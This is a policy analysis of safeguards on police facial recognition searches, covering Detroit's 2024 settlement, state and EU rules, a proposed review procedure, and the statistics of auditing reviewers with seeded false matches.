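Required fields on a form can't stop an investigator from lying, but a false entry is easier to discover and punish than an omission. Suppose a police computer system would not produce a warrant request until the investigator had described the independent evidence, listed everything that points away from the suspect, and obtained a supervisor's approval. In Robert Dillon's case, the investigator would have had to enter "none" in the first field or invent something. The second field would have required him to list the evidence in Dillon's favour that he left out of the real application.

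People also learn to fill in forms without thinking. An investigator might enter "witness identification" as independent evidence when the witness only chose from a line-up built around the match. A supervisor therefore has to apply the removal test to each entry.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit's settlement with Williams, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), comes close to this. Before a search, an examiner must record the crime, the possible role of the person in the picture, and the quality of the image. The examiner must reject the request if the image is unsuitable or the crime is not a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. The watch theft that led to Williams's arrest would not qualify for a search.

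A second examiner and a supervisor must sign any lead. The report must show the original image, any edits and anything that makes the result less reliable. It must also give the date of the candidate's photograph and the number and dates of any other photographs of that person in the gallery, because a lead is weaker than it seems if the search returned an old photograph but missed a newer one of the same person.

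Police cannot hold a photo line-up until a supervisor has confirmed that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person. A lead and a line-up pick are not enough for an arrest, even together. Two commanders must approve an arrest or a warrant request in writing, and the investigator must attach the lead report to the request.

The approval form has boxes for DNA and fingerprint matches, phone records, social media records, witness statements and other evidence. But an investigator could tick "witness statements" based on a line-up pick, although the rules exclude that, and the form has no space for evidence in the suspect's favour. The settlement also doesn't require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's answer.

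The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not propose weaker protections before then. Only Williams and the defendants can ask the court to act under the agreement, so anyone else Detroit police wrongly arrest would need to file a new lawsuit.

BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91 per cent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, whereas 60 per cent of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. That difference is too large to be chance, but it could mean either that examiners have become stricter or that they now receive harder images.

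These numbers don't show whether the arrests are sounder or whether offenders have escaped. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts requests, crimes, leads and breaches of policy, and reports no breaches for the year to 17 August. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction.

The settlement also required an audit of every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether police had independent evidence in each case, which would show how often the old rule failed. The department had to tell prosecutors about cases without such evidence. In spring 2026 a spokesperson said the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary.

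### Rules in other places

Indiana has put one of Detroit's protections into state law. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up without other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

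Legislators weakened the rule before passing it. The committee report in the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) shows that they changed "basis, independent of" the software to "other evidence, in addition to" it. A detective might argue that his own comparison of the photographs is other evidence, although it is not independent. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2025) reported in February that an earlier version also allowed a court to suppress an identification if police broke the line-up rules. The Indiana Code (2026) has a weaker penalty, which lets the defence use the breach to support a claim that the witness was mistaken.

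The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) covers more of the process. It limits searches to listed crimes, mostly serious ones, and requires a trained person to verify a result before police use it. Police need additional, independently obtained evidence to establish probable cause. Prosecutors must disclose the search, and a court can exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules. Anyone can sue to make a police agency comply.

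Kimberlee Williams's case shows a possible gap in this law. The law covers software that police use or direct others to use, but in her case a bank sent the picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran the search. If that person was a private investigator acting for the bank, the limits on searches might not apply, even though Maryland detectives acted on the result. The law also gave the state until June 2026 to develop the training that reviewers had needed since October 2024.

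Fifteen American states had some limits on police face recognition by the end of 2024, up from a dozen in 2022, according to Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2024). Montana and Utah were the first to require police to get a warrant before using it. Police must then justify the search to a judge in advance, but the judge cannot know whether it will return the right person.

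Washington State regulated plate readers in March 2026. HeraldNet's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that police may use them only for listed purposes, must delete most data after 21 days and must record when anyone accesses the data and keep that record for two years. These limits protect privacy, but they would not require an officer to reread the plate before stopping a car. Deleting data early can also remove evidence of innocence. In Dillon's case, the analyst searched the plate records four weeks after the investigator called him.

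British police work mainly under guidance. Jorgensen and colleagues describe the British approach to AI as sector-led and mostly voluntary. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to, and only two police records had appeared by 2025. The Home Office has consulted on new rules for police face recognition, and in October 2026 it asked an ethics committee to examine how police are introducing the technology, according to Eurasia Review.

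Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act forbids acting on an identification by a remote biometric system, live or retrospective, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the police, who can do the most harm with a false match, may be exempt. The EU has delayed the start of the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

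| Rule | Before the search | Review of the match | Before a line-up or arrest | Who can enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit settlement | Serious crime, trained requester, usable image | Two examiners and a supervisor | Independent evidence for either; two commanders approve an arrest | Federal court, until June 2028 | Second examiner may know the first answer; no field for contrary evidence |
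| Indiana | No requirement | No requirement | Other evidence before a line-up | Trial courts, by hearing evidence of a breach | Arrests without a line-up |
| Maryland | Listed crimes | One trained person | Independently obtained evidence for probable cause | Courts; anyone can sue for compliance | No second reviewer |
| Montana and Utah | A warrant | Outside the warrant rule | Ordinary probable cause | Courts | A warrant cannot show that the result is right |
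| Washington, plate readers | Listed purposes | Outside the limits on data | Ordinary law on stops | Courts | Confirming the plate before a stop |
| UK police guidance | Each force's policy | A trained operator | Match counts only as intelligence | Data protection regulator and courts, under general law | No statute on face searches |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Outside this article | Two competent people | Their confirmation before any action | National authorities, from December 2027 | Possible exemption for police |

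Several American bills would change the rules. One before the U.S. Congress would cut a state or local government's federal justice grant by 15 per cent for the year after that government substantially failed to comply with new rules. The Maryland General Assembly's *Law Enforcement* bill would let police search with images from cameras on the outside of homes when they investigate certain crimes. Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Minnesota legislators proposed in February 2026 to ban state and local agencies from using facial recognition.

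Rules can also expire. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras lasted from 2020 to 2023, according to Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*.

### A model procedure

The proposed procedure below starts with Detroit's rules and adds precautions supported by experiments on reviewers and witnesses. No police force has tested it as a whole.

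| Step | Person responsible | Record | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Investigator | The offence, the original image and the reason for thinking that it shows the offender | Nothing connects the person in the image with the offence |
| 2. Image check | Search operator | Face size, head angle and hidden features | The image falls below the force's tested minimum |
| 3. Search | Search operator | Software version, gallery, threshold and every candidate | No candidate reaches the threshold |
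| 4. First review | Reviewer who cannot see the score, rank or name | Differences, similarities and an answer | The answer is "different" or "inconclusive" |
| 5. Second review | Another reviewer, who cannot see the first answer | The same | The reviewer does not accept the match, unless a third reviewer settles a disagreement |
| 6. Attempt to rule the person out | Investigator | Whereabouts, physical differences, the state of the stored record and any alibi | A contradiction remains unexplained |
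| 7. Independent evidence | Investigator, then a supervisor from another team | Each item, its source and why it would exist without the match | The entry is "none" |
| 8. Line-up, if useful | Officer who does not know which person is the suspect | Video, the witness's words and the witness's confidence | The result leaves too little evidence for an arrest |
| 9. Arrest or warrant request | Supervisor, then prosecutor | The whole file, including contrary evidence | A field is blank or either person refuses |
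| 10. Outcome | Audit officer | Release, charge, conviction or acquittal | A wrongful arrest remains unexplained, in which case the force suspends searches |

Step 6 comes before step 7 because the quickest checks are better at ruling people out. The supervisor in step 7 should come from another team, since one who wants the case solved may be as eager as the detective. If the review stops at any step, the police can no longer use that match, but they can keep investigating by other means and return to the candidate if new evidence appears.

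A benefits office can follow the same sequence, with the second data source replacing independent evidence and a letter to the claimant replacing the line-up. No prosecutor is involved, so a senior caseworker should make the final decision.

### A faster route when a life is at risk

When a child has been kidnapped, police cannot wait two days for a complete form. A duty inspector should be able to authorise an urgent search by phone when someone is likely to die or suffer serious injury before the normal procedure finishes. The inspector states the reason on a recorded line, and the operator starts the search.

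Two on-call reviewers then compare the images on separate screens. Each gives an answer aloud on the recorded line before hearing the other's. Because they work at the same time, the second review adds almost no delay. It matters more in an emergency, when the reviewers are rushed and armed officers may go to the address of whoever they name.

If both accept the match, police can look for the person, watch the address or knock on the door, but they still need lawful grounds to arrest. Hearing the child inside the house would be independent evidence. If officers find a man who looks like the picture and no sign of the child, they have learned very little about whether he is the kidnapper.

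The investigator and reviewers should complete their written records within 24 hours. If they miss that deadline, the system should lock the candidate's name until the records are complete. An auditor should read every urgent case, since investigators will be tempted to call ordinary cases urgent.

### What an audit should measure

A force can have all of these records and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The most direct test is to add known false matches to the reviewers' normal workload, as White and colleagues suggested. The auditor should use photographs of volunteers, so that the test cannot lead to the arrest of a member of the public, and the system must withdraw each false match before a name reaches an investigator. The force's own software should have scored each pair above the threshold, and the picture quality should match that of real cases, because easy pairs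 would make the reviewers look better than they are.

Seeds test only the reviewers. To test the detectives, somebody from outside the force should take a random sample of closed cases and look for independent evidence, as Detroit's auditors had to. The sample needs to include cases that ended in guilty pleas, because an innocent person may have pleaded guilty. It also has to be large enough. If an auditor examines 60 arrests and finds independent evidence in all of them, the true share of arrests without such evidence could still be as high as 5 per cent.

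Managers can identify reviewers who approve nearly everything by comparing the share of candidates each one rejects. The comparison is fair only if the system assigns cases at random, because a reviewer who gets the worst images should reject more. Managers should also check whether each reviewer's rejection rate falls during a shift, since laboratory participants became more inclined to answer "same person" as a session went on.

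The system can record how long each image stayed open. A 15-second review is worth checking, but a long one is little proof of careful examination because the reviewer may have stepped away. Managers should not make the average time a target, or reviewers will keep images open to meet it.

Figures by ethnic group should cover every step, from searches and candidates to accepted matches, arrests and releases without charge. If the software returns more false candidates for one group, a gap between groups will first appear in the candidate figures, and if reviewers add to it, the gap will widen among accepted matches. BridgeDetroit reports that all nine searches in Detroit in 2025 were for Black males, so any false match would probably have identified a Black man even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

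The audit also has to follow up on people police released. An audit officer should check each case after six months, a year and two years, and find out why police or prosecutors dropped it. Some released people will be guilty and some convicted people will be innocent, so the officer needs to read the case file as well as the result. When police arrest someone after a match, they should also tell that person that software proposed their name, since the person arrested has the best reason to report a mistake.

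Cases can take longer to become public than many records are kept. Detroit must keep its search logs for at least a year, and Maryland's agencies must keep audit material for three years, but Kimberlee Williams's case became public almost five years after her arrest.

### What follows if reviewers accept 20 of 100 false matches

Suppose an auditor seeds 100 false matches over a year and the reviewers accept 20. The best estimate of their false-match acceptance rate is 20 per cent, but with only 100 seeded matches, the true rate could plausibly be from 13 to 29 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). If the auditor seeded 400 and the reviewers accepted 80, the range would narrow to about 16 to 24 per cent.

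The share of wrong names among those reviewers pass on depends on how many right and wrong candidates they receive, so it may not be 20 per cent. The table applies the result to the two earlier examples of 1,000 searches, assuming that reviewers accept 67 per cent of the right candidates. The ranges in brackets reflect only the uncertainty about the false matches.

| Real candidates | Right names passed on | Wrong names passed on | Share of names that are right |
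|---|---|---|---|
| 450 right, 181 wrong | 302 | 36 (24 to 52) | 89% (85 to 93%) |
| 90 right, 300 wrong | 60 | 60 (40 to 87) | 50% (41 to 60%) |

The same reviewers, with the same audit result, would be wrong about one name in nine in the first caseload and one in two in the second.

A real force doesn't know how many of its candidates are wrong, but it can estimate the number if the auditor seeds true matches as well:

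wrong candidates = (true acceptance rate × all candidates − accepted candidates) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

In the first caseload, reviewers see 631 candidates and accept 338. If they accept 67 of 100 seeded true matches, the estimate is (0.67 × 631 − 338) ÷ (0.67 − 0.20), or about 180 wrong candidates, which is very close to the true number. But with only 100 true seeds, the actual acceptance rate could be anywhere from 57 to 75 per cent, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 60 to 250. With 1,000 true seeds, the estimate would range from about 150 to 205, before allowing for uncertainty about the false matches. Few forces could run a test that large alone, so they should pool their results, at least where they use the same software and review method.

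Small numbers also make it hard to judge individual reviewers. If ten equally good reviewers each see ten of the seeds, there is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one will accept four or more. A manager who retrained or removed that person would usually be reacting to bad luck.

The auditor should send the 20 seeds that the first reviewer accepted to the second reviewer. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, the second would accept about four of the 20. If the second accepts 15, the second review adds little.

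All of these ranges assume that the seeds are as hard to spot as real false matches. If reviewers can recognise a seed, or the volunteers' photographs are unusually clear, the true acceptance rate could lie well outside the range. The force should also decide in advance what acceptance rate would make it suspend searches. If its limit were 10 per cent, 20 acceptances would be enough, because even the low end of the range is above that.

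### Whether to ban police face searches or regulate them

The best argument for a ban is that police have had rules for years and have often broken them. Detroit's 2019 policy did not protect Woodruff. The city agreed to stronger rules only after a lawsuit, and most people who spend weeks in jail cannot sue. The police also control the records that would reveal mistakes, and many departments don't collect them. Even after Detroit's reforms, Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches "should be zero" because the technology is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin.

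His point about reliability is weaker when the best current software is used with clear photographs. But the argument about enforcement doesn't depend on the software, because detectives who treat a lead as proof will still make wrongful arrests with a more accurate program.

Supporters of regulated use can point out that witnesses and detectives also identify the wrong people without software. A ban would not prevent those mistakes, and it would leave some violent offenders free. Michigan's state police say on their website that a ban would force examiners to analyse images manually, making investigations long and costly and putting the public at greater risk. They have an interest in keeping the state's system because they run it, but the harm to victims is real. A local ban may also make searches less visible, as when officers in Austin and San Francisco asked neighbouring agencies to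 run them.

Strict rules in Detroit cut searches by about nine-tenths without a ban, which gives this side some support. The workshop that Jorgensen and colleagues ran is weaker evidence. Its participants rejected some police uses of AI outright, including software that predicts reoffending, but did not reject live face recognition. However, half of the participants were police officers, and the group did not discuss retrospective searches separately.

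Audits could strengthen the case for either a ban or regulated use. They would support a ban if, after two years of enforced rules, outside auditors still found arrests without independent evidence, reviewers still accepted many seeded false matches, or one ethnic group still suffered most of the errors. A police force's inability to produce these figures would also support a ban. The case for regulated use would be stronger if auditors found almost no unsupported arrests in a large sample and police could show that they had used searches to solve serious crimes they would not otherwise have solved.

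Police rarely measure that last benefit, but they could. In cases that are not urgent, a force could randomly choose half of the eligible requests and withhold the search for two weeks while investigators work without it. If they solved nearly as many of these cases as the others, the searches would be adding little, but if they solved far fewer, a ban would measurably reduce the number of cases solved.

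Audits cannot settle every objection. Someone who believes that police should not search millions of driver's licence photographs will not change their mind because the searches are accurate. But a legislature does not have to set the same rule for every crime. In a bank fraud case, police usually have time to trace the money, and a false match can do an innocent person far more harm than the theft did, so banning searches would lose relatively little. In a kidnapping or murder case, a correct name is much more valuable, and a legislature could allow searches on the condition that a force publishes an independent audit every year and loses access if it doesn't.
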